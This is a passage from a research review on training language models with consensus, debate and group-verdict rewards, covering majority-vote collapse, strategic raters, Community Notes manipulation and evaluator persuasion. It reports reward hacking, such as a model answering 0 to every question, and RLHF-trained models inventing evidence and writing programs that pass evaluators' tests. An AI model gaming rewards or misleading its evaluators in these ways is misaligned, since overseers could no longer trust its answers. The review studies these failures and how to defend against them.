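To isolate the effect of discussion, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the majority answer from the first round, in which the copies had answered independently. With DPO, the version with discussion did better for all four models on both MATH and GSM8K. It gained an average of 13.3 percentage points over the untrained model, compared with 5.7 for the first-round vote. GRPO on the first-round vote gained 3.8 points on average, with very uneven results. It was the best method for Qwen-2B on both benchmarks, but it lowered Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K by 22.3 points.

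The DPO comparison gives discussion two advantages. The discussion label draws on six responses and the first-round vote on three, so a vote over six independent answers would be a fairer control. The discussion version also trained with the other copies' solutions in the prompt. Removing those solutions lowered solo accuracy on GSM8K by about 1.6 points on average across the three models tested, roughly half of discussion's lead over the first-round vote for the same models.

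There are also theoretical reasons to expect little from discussion by itself. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models agents that shift towards their peers' answers in proportion to how common those answers are. An agent's expected chance of being right then stays the same from round to round. It rises only if the agent's own criticism of what it reads favours the correct answer more than its existing belief does. Reading the same texts also makes the agents' errors more alike. In the paper's bound, N voters whose answers have correlation ρ are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

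Liu and colleagues therefore train the criticism directly. Their method shows a model two of its own solutions, often with different answers, and asks for a final answer. The reward is +1 if that answer is correct and −1 otherwise. This training improved accuracy both in discussion and alone, but unlike MACA, it requires an answer key.

### Rewarding similarity and settlement

Free text rarely matches word for word, so a consensus reward needs a measure of similarity. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, sample G answers to a prompt and give each the reward

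r(yᵢ) = (1/G) · Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where u is the similarity score that a separate model, BLEURT, gives to two texts. The samples never respond to one another. The method trains a policy to produce directly what an older technique finds by generating many candidates and picking the one most similar to the rest. In translation and news summarisation, one answer from the trained policy often matched or beat that selection. The smallest models tested, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, sometimes got worse at summarising.

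An unusual answer to a contested question may contain the one fact that the others lack, whereas unusual translations are often wrong. Suppose two answers about the city charge have a similarity of 0.8, and a third, which mentions the hospital cleaners' early shift, has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. If the reward is an answer's average similarity to all three, counting its similarity to itself as 1, the rewards are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.53. Training would therefore make the answer about the cleaners less common.

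Training can reward models for reaching a settlement even if they start from different views. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of Qwen3-14B opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. The copies discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns, stopping once GPT-4o-mini judged that they had agreed on a concrete plan. One copy then summarised the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scored the summary from 0 to 5. If the copies failed to agree, they received 0.

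The score is for the summary, but training changes the probability of the dialogue that led to it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose this because they wanted to improve negotiation and considered summarising the easier skill. They report that their model resolved conflicts substantially better than one trained alone on the same values, with no loss of general ability. However, the conflict-resolution test closely resembled the training tasks.

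The zero for disagreement creates a strong incentive to settle. If six negotiations in a batch of eight reach plans that score 3 and two fail, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. A dialogue that correctly established that the two positions were irreconcilable would receive the same penalty as a pointless quarrel. A surrender also earns as much as a fair compromise if the final plan scores equally well on the rubric. The rubric measures "Collective Agency", the research team's own standard, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

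### Penalising a discussion that spoils a good verdict

One part of the reward in *JudgePanel* is 1.0 when the three simulated speakers agree from the start, skip the discussion and are right, and 0.8 when discussion corrects a mistaken verdict. It also includes a 0.3 penalty for overturning a correct initial majority. Removing this part lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 88.6% on RewardBench and from 87.5% to 85.2% on RM-Bench, two tests of whether a judge picks the better of two answers.

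Discussions also made better training examples than independent votes. Before any reinforcement learning, a model that imitated discussions was right 83.8% of the time on RM-Bench, compared with 78.6% for one that imitated votes. But the developers had kept only discussions whose verdict matched a human label, so the method needed known answers for both imitation and reinforcement learning.

A discussion can reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning. In an example that *JudgePanel* presents as a success, the speakers compare two programs, and one speaker switches to the better program after hearing that the other mishandles negative numbers. That objection is false, because the program checks for negative numbers first. Its real fault is a missing condition that the same speaker had dismissed as redundant. The exchange would still earn the full reward for discussion quality, since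 a speaker changed sides and the verdict was right.

### Seven wrong answers out of ten

The main objection to consensus rewards is that they reinforce shared mistakes. Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem ten times. Seven samples make the same mistake and answer 12, while three give the correct answer, 15. The consensus reward is 1 for each 12 and 0 for each 15. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.65 and each 15 an advantage of −1.53. Scoring against an answer key would reverse the signs of both advantages. If training on this problem continued, the average reward would rise from 0.7 to 1 while accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

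*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Co-RL* (2026) shows that when there is one right and one wrong answer, the right one becomes more likely only if the policy already gives it more than half the time.

Discussion before the vote could make the verdict on such a problem right more often. If three copies are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right about 22% of the time, but at least one of them is right about 66% of the time. The verdict would also be right 66% of the time if a correct copy always convinced the others, as correct members did in the logic-puzzle groups. If the copies follow the majority instead, the verdict is still right only 22% of the time.

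*Co-RL* instead trains each model on labels from a different model. If one model's majority answer is wrong and its partner's is right, the first model benefits. But the partner learns from the wrong label, so it would initially get worse on that problem.

### Why training on wrong votes can still work

A policy trains on many problems at once, and all of them change the same weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that in batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction. If they don't, quadrupling the batch roughly doubles their combined effect, while the effect of the correct signal roughly quadruples once the batch is large.

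Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule that favoured short answers reduced the update's cosine with the correct direction from about 1 to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips in all five models. The wrong answer of 12 in the example is therefore fairly harmless if it comes from a slip peculiar to that problem, but dangerous if it comes from a misconception that causes similar errors on many problems.

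In the main training run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from majority votes for 20 steps. Of 66 difficult test problems on which its majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have improved by learning from other problems.

Most of the gain still came from the model more consistently giving answers it already favoured. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training on true labels. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from training on true labels. Anyone who already uses voting at inference would therefore gain little from this training. It is also unclear how far the result generalises, because Qwen models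 can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

Agreement can also rise with little benefit to accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult competition problems. The share of samples that agreed with the majority grew much faster when the reward came from majority voting than when it came from true labels, but without a matching improvement in accuracy.

### Collapse over long runs

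*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, gave 0 as its final answer to every question. On one problem, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward.

Collapse is more likely with more training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. This is compatible with the finding that errors cancel across a large batch, because the two effects operate over different periods. Wilson and colleagues tracked the errors over nine steps and found a small component that persisted from one step to the next, so the total grew slightly faster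 than chance would predict. Over hundreds of steps, a small persistent component can add up to a large error.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models how this happens. Each problem's preferred answer becomes more certain as training proceeds, but more slowly when there are more problems to share the updates. A tendency common to all problems, such as a habit of answering 0, collects signal from every one of them and doesn't slow down. If it grows large enough while many answers are still uncertain, it overrides the individual preferences. In Ding's simulations with two possible answers, collapse sets in at about

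N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln[0.096 / F(p)]), with F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where N is the number of problems, λ is the strength of the common tendency, and p is the initial probability of each problem's preferred answer. F(p) is the average push towards that answer with three samples per vote, and 0.096 is its maximum. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, the threshold is about 490 problems. With p = 0.75 it is about 10,000, and above p = 0.79 the simulated models never collapse. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to a quarter.

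These figures don't apply directly to a large language model. In a small Transformer, the theory ranked runs by their risk of collapse but underestimated how often they collapsed. Removing the common tendency from the Transformer's output prevented collapse entirely, which supports the proposed mechanism.

Developers have added safeguards against this bias. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. Co-Rewarding compares answers to related questions and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. The survey notes that such safeguards reduce the bias, but that the reward still depends on the answers the model already tends to give.

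MACA has some protection because it stores the consensus before training. A policy that answered 0 to everything would earn reward only where the earlier discussions had also ended in 0. Samanta and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with the trained model, which removes some of this protection because the new policy then influences the labels it is trained on.

### Rewards computed from arguments

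Consensus rewards count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Formal argumentation does the reverse. In the framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, a discussion is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set if the set attacks every argument that attacks it. Consider three arguments about the city charge:

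- P: the city should charge drivers, because traffic would fall.
- Q: it should not, because hospital cleaners start work before the first bus.
- R: the city will exempt cleaners on the early shift.

Q attacks P, and R attacks Q. Nothing attacks R, so R is acceptable on its own. P is acceptable relative to a set containing R, because R attacks P's only attacker. Q has no defence against R. The set {P, R} has no internal conflict, defends all its members and can't be extended, so it is a "preferred extension". A reward of 1 for answers in that set would favour recommending the charge, even if 90 of 100 people repeated Q.

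Without R, Q wins. The framework doesn't check whether R is true, so a false promise of an exemption defends P as well as a real one until somebody attacks it. Questions of value raise a different problem. If P and Q attack each other and nobody mentions an exemption, {P} and {Q} are both preferred extensions, and the developers still have to choose between them.

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) used this framework to get more training data from a small number of human preferences in a maze-solving task. Its arguments were 100 random paths through the maze, and two paths attacked each other if they were ever far apart at the same step. Preferred extensions therefore contained similar paths. People compared 100 pairs, and the method extended their preferences to 4,115 pairs by treating similar paths alike. The reward model's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.7%,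 and the policy moved sensibly through the maze instead of getting stuck. With 200 human comparisons, the method hardly changed accuracy but still improved the policy. When the researchers repeatedly collected new paths and preferences, the version with argumentation did worse than ordinary RLHF. The "arguments" contain no reasons, so the experiment shows the value of grouping similar behaviour more than the value of argument.

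*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, 2023) describes ArgRank, a method for scoring debates in ordinary language. ArgRank represents a debate as a network of statements and scores each party by the "authority" of its statements, much as a search engine ranks pages by the links they receive. Bricman and colleagues used these scores to train DebateGPT, a language model that debates copies of itself. Preliminary results were poor, and the work did not show that the model argued better after training.

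A more basic objection is that a false claim can win under a scoring rule. Three false statements that support one another can gain authority that an isolated true statement lacks. This can happen without any model intending to deceive, since training would favour whatever kinds of argument the rule scores highly.

More recent work connects the structure of arguments to known answers. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) teaches models to work out which arguments stand, starting from those that no other argument attacks. It uses supervised examples, so the result of an argument is a prediction target rather than a reward. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, a second model with fixed weights scores them, and a formula combines the scores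 into the claim's overall strength. GRPO trains the model that writes the arguments, with a reward that depends on how well that strength matches the claim's true label.

The true label prevents a well-defended falsehood from earning the full reward, but it also limits the method to claims that somebody has already checked. Labels could show whether R is true, and so whether the city plans an exemption, but not whether lighter traffic justifies the cost to the drivers who would still have to pay.

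## Who could manipulate the outcome, and what defences exist?

If a verdict decides how a model behaves, some people will want to influence that verdict. A rater can misreport their views, or an organised group can use extra accounts to distort who takes part. The model can also learn, without anyone intending it, to sway the people whose approval it is trained to earn. A small group is more vulnerable to one dishonest member than a large pool of separate raters is, but it may be better at catching a model's false claims.

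### Raters who misreport their views

Suppose five people score how strongly the model's answer should favour the city charge, from 0 (oppose it) to 10 (recommend it). The system combines their scores into a target, and the reward is highest for answers closest to it. The five people want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the system averages the scores, the target is 5, but the person who wants 6 can move it to 5.8 by reporting 10. If the system takes the median, the middle score, the target is 5 whether that person reports 6 or 10. Reporting less than 5 would move the target further from the 6 they want.

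Economists call a rule strategyproof if honesty is a participant's best choice whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here because each person has a favourite point on one scale and likes other points less the further away they are. It is not strategyproof when people score several answers separately and the answer with the highest median wins. Suppose three raters give answer A 3, 6 and 9, and give answer B 7, 5 and 8, in the same order. B wins with a median of 7 to A's 6. The second rater slightly prefers A, and can make it win by scoring it 10 instead of 6, which raises its median to 9.

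The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking, unless one person always gets their way. The theorem doesn't apply to choosing the median on a scale, but only because many of the possible rankings are ruled out in that case.

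RLHF is also vulnerable to manipulation. Its reward model tends to rank answers by Borda score, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example, three raters ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B won by 7 points to 6. If one supporter of A falsely ranks C above B, A and B tie. If two do, A wins by 6 to 5.

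### What it costs to make honesty pay

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modelled this problem with k raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its known features, and labels a fixed set of n pairs of answers. An honest rater chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights. A strategic rater labels as if they had different weights, to get a policy they like better.

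In one of their examples, adapted here to the city charge, a resident and a commuter each care about a different feature. A balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each, while a one-sided answer is worth 0.75 to the resident and nothing to the commuter. If both label honestly, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the resident could pretend to dislike the commuter's feature as much as they like their own. The balanced answer would then seem worthless to the resident, its total would fall to 0.5, and the one-sided answer would win.

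Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are open to manipulation. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that raters can't manipulate, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. With five raters, that is 20%. Their proof treats the policy as the winner of an election. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two options, which may be worthless to everybody.

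To get around this result, they add an assumption and accept a small remaining incentive to misreport. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
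4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

gain from misreporting ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of average welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ\* · k · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features. The number κ is large when a rater's comparisons give little information about some of the policies that training could produce, and κ\* measures the same thing for the best policy only. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve the most that anyone can gain by misreporting. But if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total, to keep the last term from growing. Small juries do badly because the term √(d/k) shrinks only as more people take part.

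The added assumption is that the policy can change each feature of its behaviour independently. Real features often conflict. For example, an answer that explains every group's costs can't also be brief. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median of people's weights being close to the average, which fails when a minority feels strongly. If 70 residents give a feature a weight of +1 and 30 commuters give it −4, the median is +1 but the average is −0.5. Using the median limits the effect of exaggerated weights, but it also discounts sincere strong preferences. The results are purely theoretical and have not yet been extended to nonlinear reward models.

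Some of this loss seems unavoidable. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) describes an earlier proof about an odd number of voters choosing a point on a plane. It shows that no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case than taking the median separately for each coordinate.

### Newer results on exaggeration

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF with noisy labels, a rater always gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who prefers A to B by one unit chooses A 73% of the time. If they chose as though the gap were three units, they would pick A 95% of the time and pull the model further towards A. The gain is limited because no rater can pick A more than 100% of the time. If everyone already picks their preferred answer every time, exaggeration is impossible and the method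 becomes strategyproof.

That conclusion seems to conflict with the Borda example, where raters with firm preferences gained by lying, but the two cases involve different policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, so each label moves those probabilities a little in the rater's favour. In the Borda example, training concentrates on the top-scoring answer, and a rater can gain by pushing down its closest rival. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty is closer to the Borda case.

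They also study random dictatorship, which picks one person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Lying can't help, because a person's report counts only if they are picked, and then an honest report gets them what they want. In theory the loss of welfare can be almost total. On real preference data it was smaller: 26% for chatbot answers, 16% for kidney allocation, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems, where people disagreed most. Even so, a quarter of the achievable welfare is a lot to give up if few raters would have lied.

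Payments can also encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the loss their reports cause to others. Suppose one person values A at £4 more than B, and two others value B at £3 and £2 more than A. If everyone reports honestly, B wins. If the first person claims that A is worth £6 more, A wins, but they must pay the others' combined loss of £5 for a result worth £4 to them.

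Other schemes don't require people to put a price on an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which uses other people's reports to set payments when nobody can check the truth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each worker's weight over time so that honest workers end up with more influence or pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments fit a paid workforce better than a citizens' jury, whose members might reasonably object to being charged for their opinions. Peer prediction also suits people who report separately, since jurors who have talked can agree on what to say.

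People can give inaccurate reports without lying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from incidental cues. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Excluding unreliable raters as a defence can therefore change many verdicts, which gives considerable power to whoever sets the filter.

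Group verdicts are probably more exposed to strategic misreporting than large pools of separate ratings. If each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the outcome 25% of the time in a jury of 11, but only 8% of the time among 101 raters. A strategic juror can also learn from the discussion how the others are likely to vote, which they need to know to misreport effectively. But jurors who must give reasons can be questioned, which makes it harder to invent a fact about bus timetables, though hardly any harder to fake a strong dislike of road charges. The theorems show when misreporting benefits a voter, but not how often annotators or jurors do it.

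### Organised groups and fake accounts

The bridging score in Community Notes resists the simplest form of ballot-stuffing, because approval from many like-minded accounts isn't enough to give a note a high score. But the score depends on viewpoints inferred from past ratings, and people can misrepresent their views through the ratings they give.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and X, tested the core scoring formula in simulations on past data. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% would have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. This figure doesn't account for X's other safeguards or measure how often anyone has exploited this weakness in the formula.

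The table lists the main defences they describe, all of which X uses.

| Defence | How it works | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Raters must verify a phone number from a trusted carrier | Stricter checks would exclude some legitimate contributors |
| Limits on very active raters | X recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if it falls too low | Can delay good notes |
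| Detection of correlated raters | X drops suspicious ratings, or checks how much the score changes without them | May also affect people who honestly agree |
| Random-sample check | X recalculates the score from ratings it requested, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much | Depends on people answering the requests |

The random-sample check is the most relevant to juries, because it prevents an organised group from choosing what it rates. If only a random 1% of accounts could rate a given note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to submit the same number of ratings. X gets some of this protection while still letting accounts outside the sample rate the note. Selvam and colleagues developed the check, and X deployed it before they published their results.

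Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would also make manipulation harder, but it would slow the publication of accurate notes. X has partly moved in the other direction since late 2025, when it began using a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026). This helps with the shortage of raters but makes the remaining safeguards more important.

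Organised raters can also try to keep accurate notes hidden. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 20% of raters voted down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published 1% of that side's notes, down from about 20%. The other side's notes were almost unaffected. In a polarised population, 5% of raters could be enough to suppress one side's notes.

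X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, but this filter stopped working once about 12% of simulated raters consistently voted down helpful notes, because they had shifted the consensus the filter judged them against. Reaching that share across all of X would take many accounts. By June 2025, 1.15 million people had rated notes, so even 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. Far fewer might be enough on a topic or in a language with few raters.

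Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. An auditor would need an independent way to classify the notes, because manipulation also distorts the algorithm's estimates of their leaning. Encouraging people to rate notes from both sides would also help.

X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can audit the system. This openness also helps people who want to manipulate it, but Selvam and colleagues defend the openness because it lets researchers find weaknesses and propose repairs. *Needs More Ratings* adds that nobody has formally established what bridging-based ranking guarantees, so researchers have to test it to learn its properties. The paper proposes an additional publication rule with guarantees stated as axioms that outsiders can inspect.

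A jury can be harder to manipulate than an open platform if the organisers choose its members at random from a reliable register. Suppose an organised group makes up 10% of the register. Its chance of holding a majority on a jury of 11 is about 0.03%. However, 69% of such juries would include at least one of its members, who could try to persuade the rest, so random selection protects the vote better than it protects the discussion. Using many separate juries would limit each member's influence, since no single speaker could reach them all.

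RLHF with contracted annotators already has some of these protections, because the developer knows who the annotators are and can test their work. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers labels from anonymous users, who can't feasibly be contracted or tested, and proposes filtering and weighting each user's labels instead. How people are recruited therefore matters more for preventing manipulation than whether they discuss the answers. A jury that anyone can join is probably easier to capture than a large pool of vetted annotators, because an attacker needs to control fewer people.

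### Models that learn to persuade their evaluators

A policy may learn to earn approval for wrong answers even if every rater is honest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with evaluators who worked alone and under time pressure. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test them.

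For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple cases. The table shows how human evaluations changed after training.

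| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong evaluations | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity, but their detector did no better than chance. It had been almost perfect at identifying a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

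Researchers who later examined the code found serious problems with the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each, so it usually lacked the information to answer. The reward models received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. This setup can hardly reward accuracy, so the model can learn little except how to sound convincing.

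The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer policy that could read longer texts and reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed most of the story again, accuracy was lower but did not fall during training, so the newer policy or the added reasoning must also have made a difference. They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

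Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check. The human results are still good evidence that these particular models became more misleading, but weak evidence that RLHF does this when the reward model has the information needed to judge an answer. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

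The dispute also matters for simulated juries. Suppose a real jury reads a traffic study before rejecting an answer, but the reward model that predicts its votes sees only the answer. The policy could then learn to misquote the study without losing reward. Developers should give the reward model the same documents and arguments that the jurors had, and check its predictions against new jury verdicts as the policy changes.

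### Does discussion expose a misleading answer or spread it?

Nobody discussed the answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but discussion could change the result. Suppose a wrong answer convinces each of five jurors 65% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote without discussion would accept it 76% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person. If any juror who noticed the error could always demonstrate it to the rest, the jury would accept the answer only when all five missed it, or 12% of the time. If the jurors who noticed the error always gave in to the majority, the jury would still accept the answer 76% of the time. The 12% is optimistic because the same trick would probably fool several jurors at once.

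In the human experiments described earlier, one correct member was enough to convince a group in the logic puzzles, but in an early version of *MicroTalk*, bad arguments misled almost as many workers as good ones corrected. An invented quotation is more like the logic puzzles, because one juror can expose it by showing that it isn't on the page. An answer about the city charge that uses only true facts but leaves out the early-shift cleaners is harder to expose, unless a juror happens to know about them.

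Carro and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using arguments written by AI models. Reading a debate between two models made people more accurate, but discussing it afterwards didn't expose many more errors or spread them further. Hearing one model argue for one side did not help individual judges. An opposing argument therefore looks like a better defence than discussion among people who have all read the same text. Developers can't rely on it completely, because critics trained to win can also mislead a judge.

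The debating models in that study had not been trained on the group's verdicts, and such training could change the result. If a jury reliably catches false quotations, the policy gets no reward for them, but it still gets rewarded for faults the jury can't catch, such as misleading emphasis or a mistake that all the jurors share. Training would probably make those faults more common. This is a conjecture, but Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming, where the trained model made fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

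A model that takes part in the discussion can also influence the verdict by changing participants' opinions. The Habermas Machine writes the statements that people read before they vote, and participants' opinions moved closer together during the process. If reinforcement learning rewarded such a model for approval, the model could increase its reward either by describing people's views better or by changing them. Developers could record participants' opinions before the discussion and ask a group that had not spoken to the model whether the final statement was fair and accurate.

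Groups should therefore be harder to mislead than individual raters when one member can disprove a false claim. They offer little extra protection against claims that no member can check, and a confident juror who is persuaded by a misleading answer may persuade the others. Researchers could measure which effect is larger by showing answers from Wen and colleagues' original and trained models to individuals and to groups, with the same total working time for each.

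## How could a limited number of group verdicts guide a large training run?

Group discussion takes far more of people's time than separate rating. If five people spend 15 minutes discussing which of two answers is better, their verdict takes 75 person-minutes, while one person judging alone might need a minute. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,700 person-hours by separate rating and 125,000 by discussion.

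Developers could reduce the number of group verdicts they need by training a model to predict them, choosing comparisons more carefully, asking groups for rules instead of verdicts, or simulating the participants. Each method relies on a model for part of the work and is useful only if the results still match what real groups would decide.

### What one verdict costs

The figure of 75 person-minutes is close to what a real project needed. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight moderated video discussions that Google DeepMind held with 44 people in the United States. Each group discussed six to nine chatbot exchanges, and each participant received $150 for two hours, including preparation. That works out to 73–110 person-minutes and $92–$138 per exchange. Moderators, outside experts and the researchers' time cost extra. At the participants' hourly rate, 125,000 person-hours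 would cost $9.4 million.

One discussion can yield six comparisons if the group ranks four answers, which lowers the time needed to 12.5 person-minutes per pair, or about 21,000 person-hours for 100,000 pairs. But the six pairs all concern the same prompt, so a reward model learns less from them than from six pairs on different prompts. People who work alone can also rank answers, and if one person needs five minutes to rank four, discussion still takes 15 times as many person-minutes.

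A group could also discuss a topic once and then judge many answers about it. Suppose five jurors talk about road charges for 15 minutes, and each then privately makes 20 related comparisons at one minute each. The 20 verdicts take 175 person-minutes, or 8.75 per verdict, compared with 5 for five separate ratings without discussion. This works well if what the jurors learned, such as when the hospital cleaners start work, matters for all 20 comparisons. Sharing one discussion would save much less time on a random sample of chatbot prompts, which rarely share a topic.

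Another option is to discuss only disputed cases. Annotators disagreed about 24% and 39% of the pairs in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. If 100,000 pairs each received three quick ratings and raters disagreed at those rates, the rating and discussion together would take between 35,000 and 54,000 person-hours.

A cheaper filter could send groups only the answers a model is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence made fact-checking more accurate than using either alone. But a model may be confident about an answer with a flaw that only a local commuter would notice, and this filter would never send that answer to a group.

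### Predicting verdicts as the policy changes

Developers could fit a reward model to the group verdicts, which is the usual way to apply a limited number of human judgments to a large training run. For the price of 100,000 one-minute ratings, they could buy about 1,300 discussions. If the number of labels limits the gain, then under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues found, 1,300 verdicts would allow about 79% of the gain from 100,000 equally good labels. Group verdicts could make up the difference if they were enough better than separate ratings, but nobody has tested this.

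The harder problem is that the policy changes during training. At first the reward model scores answers like those the groups judged. Suppose the groups approved of answers about the city charge that mentioned the cleaners' early shift. The reward model may learn that mentioning cleaners earns approval. Later the policy starts to invent quotations from cleaners. The reward model gives these answers high scores, although no group has seen any like them.

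How much such errors reduce the benefit of training depends on how much they vary relative to the true quality of answers. If errors and true quality are independent and normally distributed, 80% of any rise in the reward model's predicted score is real when the errors' standard deviation is half that of true quality, 50% when the two standard deviations are equal, and 20% when the errors' is twice as large. Training can move the policy from the first case towards the last, because its answers become less like the ones people judged and differ less obviously in quality from one another.

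New verdicts on the policy's latest answers can correct the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for collecting feedback. The offline version of RLHF collected all its choices between answers from the starting model. A periodic version collected choices in batches of 25,600, using answers from the newest policy for each batch, and retrained after each one. An online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. With the same number of choices, the periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one.

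In earlier online algorithms, frequent updates caused performance to collapse after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that determines how strongly an answer is reinforced.

Developers with a budget of 1,000 discussions should therefore spread them over the run. They might hold 200 at the start and 200 more at each of four later stages, always on answers from the current policy. Groups must then be available during training, which is harder to organise than a single round of annotation.

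### Choosing which comparisons to discuss

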